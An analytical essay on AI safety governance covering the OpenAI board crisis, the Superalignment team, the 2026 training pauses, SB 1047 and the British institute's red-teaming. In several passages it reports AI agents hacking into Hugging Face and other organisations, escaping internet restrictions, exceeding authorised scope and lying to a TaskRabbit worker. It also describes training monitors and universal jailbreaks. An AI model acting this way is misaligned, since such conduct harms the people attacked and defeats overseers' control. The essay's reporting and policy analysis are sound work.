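Anthropic reasonably argues that one company's pause may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But it already had rivals in 2023, and the pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep. Uncertainty about thresholds is a weaker reason for dropping it. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It could do this because those safeguards were manageable, so the expected burden of the next ones probably mattered more than the difficulty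 of measurement.

The new reports did give outsiders more to criticise, as METR's reviews showed. Anthropic has continued to change the policy often, and its list of versions shows three further revisions by the end of May.

### The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman

Few people concerned with AI safety have had as much formal authority as OpenAI's board did in November 2023. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November four of the six directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

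The directors had a legal right to dismiss Altman but had not prepared the people whose support they needed. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, learned of the decision just before the public did and offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had a financial reason to sign, because they would soon be able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

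Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. In return, the departing directors got an outside investigation of the events, and Altman initially had to stay off the board. He rejoined it in March 2024, when the investigation ended.

The directors may not have been trying to stop anything dangerous when they fired Altman. OpenAI's summary of the investigation attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it almost impossible for the board to know how well they worked. These accounts are compatible, because a board can't oversee safety without information it trusts.

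Haydn Belfield argued in 2020 that AI workers had bargaining power because their skills were scarce. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used that power to defeat the company's board, some of whose members had joined partly because they were concerned about safety.

### The Superalignment team

Sutskever was also trying to influence OpenAI through the Superalignment team, which he and Jan Leike had started in July 2023. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. This promise was more useful than a title or a place on a committee, because computing power is what AI researchers most need for experiments.

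Sutskever and Leike could choose the team's research and recruit people. They had no right to delay a product or to claim the computing power if managers gave it to someone else. The team published research on whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. But in May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and never provided the full 20 per cent.

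Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI closed the team, moving its work into other research groups. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic.

Within two weeks of Leike and Sutskever's resignations, OpenAI had created a Safety and Security Committee of its board, with Altman as a member. In September 2024 it removed Altman from the committee, put Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, in charge, and said that the committee could delay releases. The resignations may have contributed to these changes, although OpenAI didn't say so. If they did, Leike and Sutskever brought about more formal oversight by resigning than they had while at the company.

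After closing its Superalignment team, OpenAI closed two more safety teams, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. They were AGI Readiness, which Miles Brundage had worked on, and Mission Alignment, which OpenAI closed in early 2026.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, telling The Next Web that it had research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that both accounts describe senior staff in existing teams taking responsibility for different risks, but disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Dividing the work could have put expertise closer to the people building the models,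 but Constantin warned in the original article that no single team now had a complete view of the risks.

OpenAI faced considerable commercial pressure. ETV Bharat reported in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. Its annual revenue had reached about $40 billion, but Anthropic's had grown faster, from $9 billion to $47 billion in about five months.

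### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives an initial count of 1,134 signatories, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories included Sutskever, who by then ran his own company.

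Most signatories had no authority over their companies' plans, but some had a great deal, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement was therefore not a protest by staff against management, as the Project Maven letter at Google had been. The signatories' requests were mainly to the government, which made the statement easier for senior people to sign and meant that no company had to act straight away.

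OpenAI responded favourably. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said it believed AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work on this led by the US government. Each company might prefer that everyone slowed down but would fall behind if it did so alone, an obstacle Axios described in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

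By September, Altman was discussing a possible voluntary pause with rival companies. He raised it at a staff meeting after several resignations and public warnings from former researchers, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The next day, Amodei published his essay on slowing down. The statement had probably made such talk easier, since executives could point to more than a thousand of the industry's own employees who backed it. But the White House Accord at the end of September dealt with controls and audits, not ways to slow development.

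The signatories gave up very little for this, but they had also asked for much less than the four directors who fired Altman or the leaders of Superalignment. Three of those directors lost their seats, and the Superalignment leaders lost their team.

### What caused the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times between July and September.

| When | What OpenAI held back | Reported reason | Source |
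|---|---|---|---|
| July | Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI |
| Before 18 August, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | OpenAI |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The need for safer training systems and better evidence of good behaviour | OpenAI |
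| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Internal evaluations | OpenAI |
| September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Agents that had got round internet restrictions or probed government websites | Associated Press |
| September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Reuters |

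Anthropic also held back work. In April it restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. On 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, it announced that it had halted external hacking evaluations. It had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause by then, so that pledge can't have been the reason.

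OpenAI first paused training runs in response to an incident that its internal rules had failed to prevent. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that its monitoring had focused on the work it thought most dangerous and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It also concluded that it needed to go beyond its Preparedness Framework.

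The 7 August decision about Astra is better evidence that internal rules can work. Employees tested the unreleased model, compared the results with a threshold written in advance, and restricted work on it by the next day. Outsiders could not have prompted that finding because they had no way of knowing what Astra could do. The decision also came about a week after the Preparedness team was reportedly broken up, so the process could still produce an unwelcome result under the new arrangement.

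But OpenAI was already tightening its security because of Hugging Face, which made new restrictions easier to impose. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of the AI safety group Palisade Research, thought OpenAI should have paused Astra straight after the attack, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't mention the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders can't tell whether it pushed for the restrictions or whether management accepted everything it recommended.

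Public pressure explains less of what happened in July, because OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the attack, before employees published their statement. Pressure may have had more effect on what the company disclosed. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August, a day after reports spread that the Preparedness team had been closed. "We always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety, Altman wrote, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). By September, incidents, resignations and public criticism were coming so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

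Internal tests seem to have had the most effect on decisions about releases. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before either company had disclosed a serious breach, and OpenAI reportedly stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. Training stopped only after real attacks, perhaps because a training pause slows down everything that comes after it, whereas a company that delays a release loses sales but can keep developing the model.

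The August changes also gave some employees more power over training. OpenAI's monitoring system now checks training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and sends an urgent alert if a model seems to have crossed an important security boundary. If safety, security and research staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing costs of the activity it monitors. Safety staff could only recommend safeguards to management under the Preparedness Framework, but this rule lets them interrupt a training run and explain afterwards.

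## Which traits and strategies made them effective?

Some people who tried to build AI safety institutions succeeded, while others with similar skills failed. Political scientists have studied the same puzzle in American education, energy and disaster policy, where there are enough cases to count. Their studies suggest entrepreneurs make policy change more likely, but provide less evidence on why some do better than others.

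### Evidence from other policy fields

In *Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation* (1997), the political scientist Michael Mintrom studied the spread of school choice, which lets parents choose their child's school. He surveyed education policy specialists in the 48 contiguous states, and their answers identified entrepreneurs promoting the idea in 26 states. He then used event history analysis, which estimates what makes a state more likely to act in a given year if it hasn't already. Between 1987 and 1992, the presence and actions of an entrepreneur significantly raised the chance that a legislature would consider school choice and the chance that it would approve it, even after Mintrom controlled for rival explanations.

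This design includes states that did nothing and states without an entrepreneur, which a collection of success stories would leave out. Its weak point is the survey, because specialists may remember an advocate better if the legislature took up the idea. An ambitious advocate may also choose a state where the idea already has a good chance. Either would make entrepreneurs look more effective than they were.

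Arnold (2021), in *Does Entrepreneurship Work?*, studied New York State's dispute over fracking, which extracts oil and gas by breaking up underground rock. The state had suspended the practice while it wrote new rules. Between 2008 and 2012, hundreds of towns, villages and cities passed measures, most of them against fracking. Arnold found that entrepreneurs made a municipality substantially more likely to adopt a policy, and that some types of entrepreneur had more effect than others.

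Arnold's *A threat‑centered theory of policy entrepreneurship* (2021) explains how she found these entrepreneurs. In 2014 she surveyed the clerks of 1,539 municipalities, because clerks take the minutes at public meetings and tend to know who has been lobbying the council. About 31 per cent replied, and 71 of them named a local campaigner against fracking. She set a low bar for counting someone as an entrepreneur so that she would also find people who had failed.

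The clerks were recalling events from up to six years earlier. In previous research, clerks' ratings of campaigners' success correlated fairly well with the policies that municipalities passed (0.66 for opponents of fracking and 0.72 for supporters). But that comparison covered only campaigners whom the clerks remembered.

Arnold also looked at where entrepreneurs emerged. Local wealth, voting habits and earlier environmental laws mostly did not predict this, which makes it less likely that campaigners simply went where they were likely to win. The presence of an opponent was a better predictor. In 2010, an anti-fracking campaigner was about 33 percentage points more likely to emerge in a municipality where a pro-fracking campaigner had already been active.

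*Understanding Local Fracking Regulation* (Arnold) reported that opponents of fracking did better when they understood local politics and knew the subject. *Social Networks and Policy Entrepreneurship* (Arnold, Nguyen Long and Gottlieb, 2016) used 931 newspaper articles to map who was connected to whom in fracking disputes. Opponents, who wanted to change how things were usually done, did better when they brought in newcomers, while supporters did better when they had strong ties to the main decision-makers. Both sides benefited from having more allies. *Policy Networks And Innovation Diffusion* (Mintrom and Vergari, 1998) similarly found that school choice campaigners who were more involved in policy networks were more likely to achieve their goals in the legislature.

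*Policy Entrepreneurs, Legislators, and Agenda Setting* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2019) surveyed state legislators across the US about disaster preparedness and relief. Legislators who reported contact with a policy entrepreneur were more likely to have introduced a bill on the subject, and they were particularly receptive to people who brought new and reliable information. The survey can't show whether the contact or the plan for a bill came first, because a legislator who is already planning a disaster bill will attract people who want to help write it. The finding is also about introducing bills, many of which never pass.

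An experiment can help separate cause from effect. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) contacted state legislators about AI policy and measured whether they clicked on links and signed up for a webinar. Compared with a control group, engagement was 28 per cent higher among legislators who received expert information and 34 per cent higher among those who received a story. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one. A story such as GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker may therefore get a legislator's attention at least as well as a table of test results, although clicking on a link doesn't commit a legislator to any action.

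### Mintrom and Norman's list

In *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change* (2009), Mintrom and Phillipa Norman listed four things that effective entrepreneurs tend to do well. The first is social acuity, which means understanding other people's motives and concerns and seeing how a proposal would look to them. Anthropic's 2023 request for more NIST funding, which did not mention human extinction, is a good example.

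Entrepreneurs also define problems, because the way people describe a problem affects which solution seems natural. Regulation seems natural if the problem is that AI companies are reckless, but if governments don't know what AI models can do, a testing institute makes more sense. The British and American institutes grew out of the second description.

Team building matters because few people have all the skills a campaign needs. Ian Hogarth could attract researchers to the British taskforce, but he was new to the civil service and relied on Ollie Ilott to get decisions from it.

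The last item, leading by example, means putting an idea into practice on a small scale before asking others to adopt it. This shows that the idea can work and that its promoters believe in it. Anthropic did this when it published a frontier safety policy in 2023 before any law required one, although it dropped the pledge to pause in 2026.

The list is useful for describing a campaign but hard to test, because social acuity is easiest to recognise once the outcome is known. The OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman misjudged how the staff would react. If the staff had accepted the decision, people might now praise the directors for acting quickly and keeping it secret.

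*Wind(ow) of Change* reviewed 229 articles on entrepreneurs' characteristics and strategies, published between 1984 and 2017. But case studies of success dominate this field, so researchers may keep finding a trait among successful entrepreneurs without checking whether unsuccessful ones had it too.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the best-known failure in AI safety policy, had skilled promoters, a detailed proposal and famous supporters. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, was one of its official sponsors.

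The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold that few if any models had reached. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyber-attack on essential services. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

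Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Some opponents argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate AI. Others feared that developers would stop publishing open models, which anyone can download and alter, if courts could hold them liable for what other people did with the models. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it.

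Wiener made large concessions in August. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had suggested some of these changes, and it then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the other big developers still opposed the bill.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, though smaller models might be just as dangerous, and did not account for whether a model was used in risky settings. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise the state on AI.

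Newsom's stated reason probably wasn't the whole explanation, because exactly a year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 calculations. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It contains no duty to prevent critical harms, no compulsory audits and no shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed it, and opposition was much weaker than in 2024. The change in requirements therefore seems to explain Newsom's change of mind better than the way the bill selected models.

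### Eight attempts compared

The table below compares four attempts that created an institute or won access to a company with four that failed. The same rules apply to every case:

- Technical standing is "yes" if at least one leading promoter had done technical AI research before the attempt began.
- Sponsor is "yes" if the person who could make the final decision publicly backed the specific proposal first, and "partly" if the backing was vague or didn't last.
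- Ready proposal is "yes" if someone had written down the specific measure before the political opening came, and "partly" if only the general idea existed.
- Money is "yes" if a funder had already committed money to the body or work in question, and "partly" if it promised money but didn't deliver it all. Money for campaigning doesn't count.
- Coalition is "broad" if the public supporters included both AI developers and people independent of them.
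- Framing is the main reason that the promoters gave in public.
- Result is the position at the end of November 2026.

| Attempt | Technical standing | Sponsor | Ready proposal | Money | Coalition | Framing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Broad | Extreme risks and national security | Running, without a statute |
| US institute, 2023 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Broad | Safe and trustworthy AI | Running, but without public reports or a permanent head |
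| Australian institute, 2023–25 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Narrow | Public trust and a promise made at Seoul | Running, with a small budget |
| METR's access to Anthropic, 2023–26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Broad | Independent checks on companies' claims | Six staff inside, at Anthropic's discretion |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Broad | Catastrophic harm | Vetoed |
| US bills to make the institute permanent, 2024 | No | No single decision-maker | Yes | Yes | Broad | Innovation and standards | Expired without a full vote |
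| British law on frontier AI, 2024–26 | No | Partly | No | Yes | Narrow | Binding rules for the most powerful models | No law |
| Superalignment team at OpenAI, 2023–24 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Narrow | Control of AI that is smarter than people | Closed after ten months |

The successes and failures differ most clearly in the sponsor column. Three of the four successes had full backing from the person with the authority to approve them, and none of the failures did. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo could create the American institute inside her own department even though it had little money and no AI researcher among its main promoters.

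But this column is partly circular. Once the decision-maker has publicly backed a proposal, most of the persuading is over, so a sponsor may be an early sign of success as much as a cause of it. To explain the result, we would need to know how the promoters won the sponsor over, and the public record is weakest on this point.

The attempts also differed in how much they required. The four successful ones needed something a minister or chief executive could grant alone and later take back. Three of the failures needed a new law, and the Superalignment team wanted a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which other teams also wanted. More people have a chance to block a law, though AI laws can pass, as the EU's AI Act and SB 53 did.

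Eight cases are too few to support firm conclusions, especially since they are among the best documented and someone else might code several of them differently. The British institute, for instance, is coded "yes" for technical standing because of Nitarshan Rajkumar, the technology secretary's adviser. If only Hogarth and Matt Clifford counted as leading promoters, it would be coded "no".

### National security and summit deadlines

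Presenting AI risk as a national security problem gave politicians a reason to support testing regardless of their views on regulation, and helped both institutes survive a change of government.

The same framing also had drawbacks. It left little room for work on bias, which the British institute gave up in 2025. It also strengthened the security agencies' case for doing the testing themselves. If a model's hacking ability is a military secret, the National Security Agency is an obvious body to measure it, and public reports look like a risk. This argument had helped to save the American centre in 2025, but it was part of the reason the centre lost influence in 2026.

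A summit can help an entrepreneur by giving a politician a public deadline, as Bletchley did for Rishi Sunak. The Paris summit did the same for the companies that had promised at Seoul to publish safety policies. Australia's promise at Seoul had no deadline, and the government took 18 months to announce an institute.

A deadline prompts action only if missing it would hurt someone with the power to act. The American bills of 2024 were due to lapse at the end of that Congress, but many Republicans had good reason to let them expire.

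### Respected recruits and small beginnings

Hiring a few respected people first makes it easier to hire others. Bengio's place on the British taskforce's advisory board probably helped it recruit. Respected recruits also gave AI companies someone to deal with who understood their models.

But a reputation helps only with people who share the standards it is based on. The Superalignment team had two of the most respected scientists in AI, and OpenAI's managers still turned down its requests for computing power. In Washington, some NIST staff reportedly threatened to resign because of Paul Christiano's reputation in AI safety, and Collin Burns lost his job because he had worked at Anthropic. Hogarth had an advantage because Sunak's office wanted the kind of people he was trying to hire.

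Policy entrepreneurs can win agreement more easily by starting with a small voluntary body. Political scientists call one version of this "salami tactics", in which an entrepreneur divides a large goal into parts and asks for one at a time. Arnold found signs of this tactic in New York, where places with more campaigning against fracking passed more policies and, under some conditions, passed them in a sequence that fits it.

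The British institute was a small first step, since companies risked little by agreeing to voluntary tests. Wiener instead began with a demanding bill in 2024, which was vetoed, and returned with a narrower one, SB 53, in 2025. The first bill may still have helped, because SB 53 looked moderate by comparison and the veto led to an expert report that he could draw on.

The danger of starting with voluntary measures is that binding ones may never follow. Once voluntary testing works reasonably well, ministers have less reason to spend time on a law, and companies can cite their cooperation as proof that a law is unnecessary. Britain's promised legislation had not arrived three years after the institute opened. The Australian government returned to the idea of mandatory rules only after the Medicare breach.

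### Winning both parties

American advocates of AI safety have often tried to keep the subject from becoming partisan. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) examined whether and how people had managed this in state legislatures. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states took part. They also followed AI bills through committee hearings, debates and votes in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

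Republicans and Democrats in the survey largely agreed on general questions. About 65 per cent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats regarded AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern. The parties disagreed more about what the state should do. Two-thirds of Democrats favoured formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

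Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own capacity and expertise in AI, which is what a testing institute does. People who agree that AI is risky may therefore still disagree about whether the government should employ people to study it. Requiring companies to assess the risks of some products did better, with 45 per cent support and no significant gap between the parties.

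Greg Chaney, a Republican state representative in Idaho, got around such divisions by shifting the focus of a bill from bias to transparency. Some courts use software to predict how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. In 2019, Chaney introduced a bill that would have required proof that these tools were free of bias. Opponents denied that the software was biased and said the bill was unnecessary. Chaney and his allies then began to talk about "black box" technology, meaning software whose workings are hidden. He dropped the bias requirement and kept a rule that companies must open the tools to public inspection, even if they claimed trade secrets. The original bill had narrowly passed its committee, but the amended version passed the legislature unanimously.

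Chaney's main ally was Jeff Clayton, the head of a trade association for bail insurers. These companies would lose business if courts released more defendants without bail, so they had a commercial interest in stricter rules for the software. Jacobson and colleagues noticed that industries threatened by AI can persuade Republicans to support regulation, and that these industries are often better at lobbying than the new AI companies.

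In Colorado, the choice of subject and witnesses seems to have affected whether AI bills won votes from both parties. A 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition covered schools as well as the police. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it.

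Jacobson and colleagues describe "subsystem shopping", in which an entrepreneur attaches a new issue to whichever established policy area has the most favorable politics. The British and American institutes did something similar when they moved from "safety" to "security" and "standards".

They also warn that early agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some of these employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. It may be that Democrats saw the first law as a beginning while Republicans thought it was enough. Bipartisan support for voluntary testing of frontier models could hide the same disagreement.

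The survey results call for caution because the response rate was about 2 per cent, only about 40 of the respondents were Democrats, and nobody from California took part. The study ended in 2022, so it provides little evidence about frontier models or politics after ChatGPT. Its case studies include only bills that became law, as Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge, so they can't show how often the same tactics fail.

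The 2024 attempts include some of the missing failures. The federal bills followed much of the study's advice. They had Republican and Democratic sponsors, provisions for voluntary testing, and language about innovation and standards. They still expired, partly because Republicans associated the institute with Biden, regardless of how the bills described it. In California, the main argument over SB 1047 was among Democrats, and a Democratic governor vetoed it, so support from both parties wouldn't have solved Wiener's main problem there.

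Bipartisan support may do more to help an institution survive than to create it. Sunak and Raimondo could each set up an AI safety institute without the opposition's help, but their successors could have closed it. Both institutes survived the change of government, although AI companies' support and the difficulty of closing an existing body may explain this as well as bipartisan support does.

### How much credit do the entrepreneurs deserve?

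People know the names of successful founders because their institutions exist. Someone who wrote an equally good proposal in a country that ignored it is much harder to find. Researchers who start from institutions and look for the people responsible will nearly always find someone energetic and well connected, but they will miss the people with the same traits who failed.

Evidence from other fields shows how misleading this can be. Campaigners failed to change the degree requirements for nurses in three American states, while a fourth state made the change without a campaigner. Thailand adopted a new vaccine programme without a clear entrepreneur. Policy can change because officials already want the change, or because the problem has become too obvious to ignore.

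In AI, the obvious rival explanation is the release of ChatGPT. Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark published a plan for government testing in 2021, and no government built an institute in response. In 2023 Clark had much the same expertise and was promoting a similar idea, but politicians had now seen what a chatbot could do. His skills can't explain the difference between the two years, which probably came from ChatGPT's release and the warnings and publicity that followed.

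But ChatGPT became famous in every rich country at about the same time, and a year later only Britain and the United States had announced institutes, so something else must explain why those two moved first. In Britain, Sunak was interested in the subject, had already set aside £100 million, and had capable advisers. Google DeepMind also had its headquarters in London. With so few countries to compare, nobody can say whether Sunak would have built much the same institute with different advisers.

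No public account establishes who persuaded Sunak to act. It may have been a policy entrepreneur, or he may have convinced himself after talking to the companies. If he convinced himself, his advisers and Hogarth deserve more credit for deciding what kind of institute Britain got than for getting it created.

Participants wrote many of the accounts, and they had reasons to make their own part look important. Hogarth was recruiting staff, for example, and the Australian campaigners at Good Ancestors were raising money. These motives don't make their accounts false. Failed campaigners usually write less, because they have less to advertise.

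Internal documents are a useful check on claims about who was influential. The unredacted parts of the Australian government's brief, for instance, mention summit promises but no campaigners. Similar papers from British and American officials, if released, might show that some well-known founders mattered less than their reputations suggest and that some unknown officials mattered more.

Many of the traits people admire in the founders were also present in people whose efforts failed. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had more technical standing than almost anyone at the British taskforce. The senators who wanted to make the American institute permanent had a finished bill, allies in both parties and letters of support from industry. The promoters of SB 1047 had the backing of famous scientists, a clear account of the danger and a willingness to compromise.

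Wiener's two bills offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The same governor vetoed the first and signed the second a year later. Wiener's skills and his concern about catastrophe had hardly changed, but he asked for less the second time, with an expert report behind him and weaker opposition from the companies.

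## How do people and bodies without formal authority change decisions?

Rishi Sunak's 2023 deal with the AI companies did not define "early or priority access" to their models. TIME has described the bargaining that followed, in which the British government had no power to make the companies grant the access it wanted.

### The bargain over model weights

Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers, examine how it works inside and retrain it. On a secure government machine, testers could also have asked the model about nuclear secrets or dangerous viruses without the company seeing their questions.

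The companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting their systems from theft. If one government got the weights, others would probably ask for them too, including some that weren't democracies.

No British law would have stopped the companies from withholding their models altogether. Britain's main offer was knowledge that the companies lacked. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because the testers need very sensitive information. Britain could also refuse to cooperate on such tests, or threaten to pass a law. But Sunak was in no hurry to legislate, and his government wanted the same companies to invest in Britain.

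Officials gave way because they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, without the weights. They also thought it was more important to keep the companies friendly, because the whole project depended on access that a company could end at any time. They privately conceded that they should never have asked for the weights.

Remote tests of the models would run on the companies' own computers. If employees could see the questions, a company could train its model to behave well on those questions. The companies therefore agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to enter classified information.

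Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that testers can ask a model about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. If the model gives detailed and correct advice on experiments with the harmless virus, it could do the same for the dangerous one.

The agreement took time to produce results. In May 2024 a British research body complained that three of the four main developers had failed to give the institute the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models (Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024)). By January 2025, according to TIME, the institute had tested at least three frontier models before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Irving said that the institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it ever needed them.

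### Finding flaws for companies to fix

With this access, the institute could find faults in a company's safeguards and report them privately. Its red-teamers look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that makes a model answer many kinds of requests it should refuse. The company then decides whether to fix the fault, and the testers may try again. Companies have reason to cooperate because they would rather learn about a flaw from a discreet government team than from a criminal.

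The clearest example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to an article from the think tank CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. The article's author held a fellowship in Google's public policy programme, and the institute also tests Google's models.

In a September 2025 post, OpenAI said that the American centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day. Anthropic said in a post that month that one universal jailbreak had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies benefit from looking responsive, but admitting to flaws is also slightly embarrassing.

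The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts tried to get answers from each model that might help someone misuse biology. They broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second model's safeguards required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

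In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers presented the seven-hour figure as an improvement "between model generations", which makes it sound more general than it is. The figure compares two unnamed models on one kind of request, and the institute found much less progress on other kinds of misuse and at some other companies. It had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems, so the figure may already be out of date.

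The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the institute's work. Several companies had added new safety training and separate systems to monitor conversations, and they would probably have done some of this without the institute. But the institute also found that more capable models weren't much harder to break. Scores on a standard test of ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The strength of a model's safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the company put into them, so an outside tester who shows a company where to direct that effort could help strengthen them.

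Safeguards that eventually fail can still be useful because they delay the point when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to repair software or prepare for a new kind of attack.

Companies also mention outside tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models describing their abilities and risks. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the British tests in the documents they released with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These acknowledgements confirm that the tests took place, but not that the results changed anything. When the British and American institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, they found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards, and Anthropic released it. The model may not have been capable enough for this to be very dangerous.

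### Publishing the results on Mythos

The institute can also publish its findings, so that customers, investors and other governments can judge a company's claims for themselves. This gives a company that cares about its reputation a reason to act before the findings come out.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at hacking for general release. A company may benefit from describing its product as dangerously powerful, and sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that governments wanted independent verification, and that the British institute was well placed to provide it because it had given models the same hacking tests since 2023.

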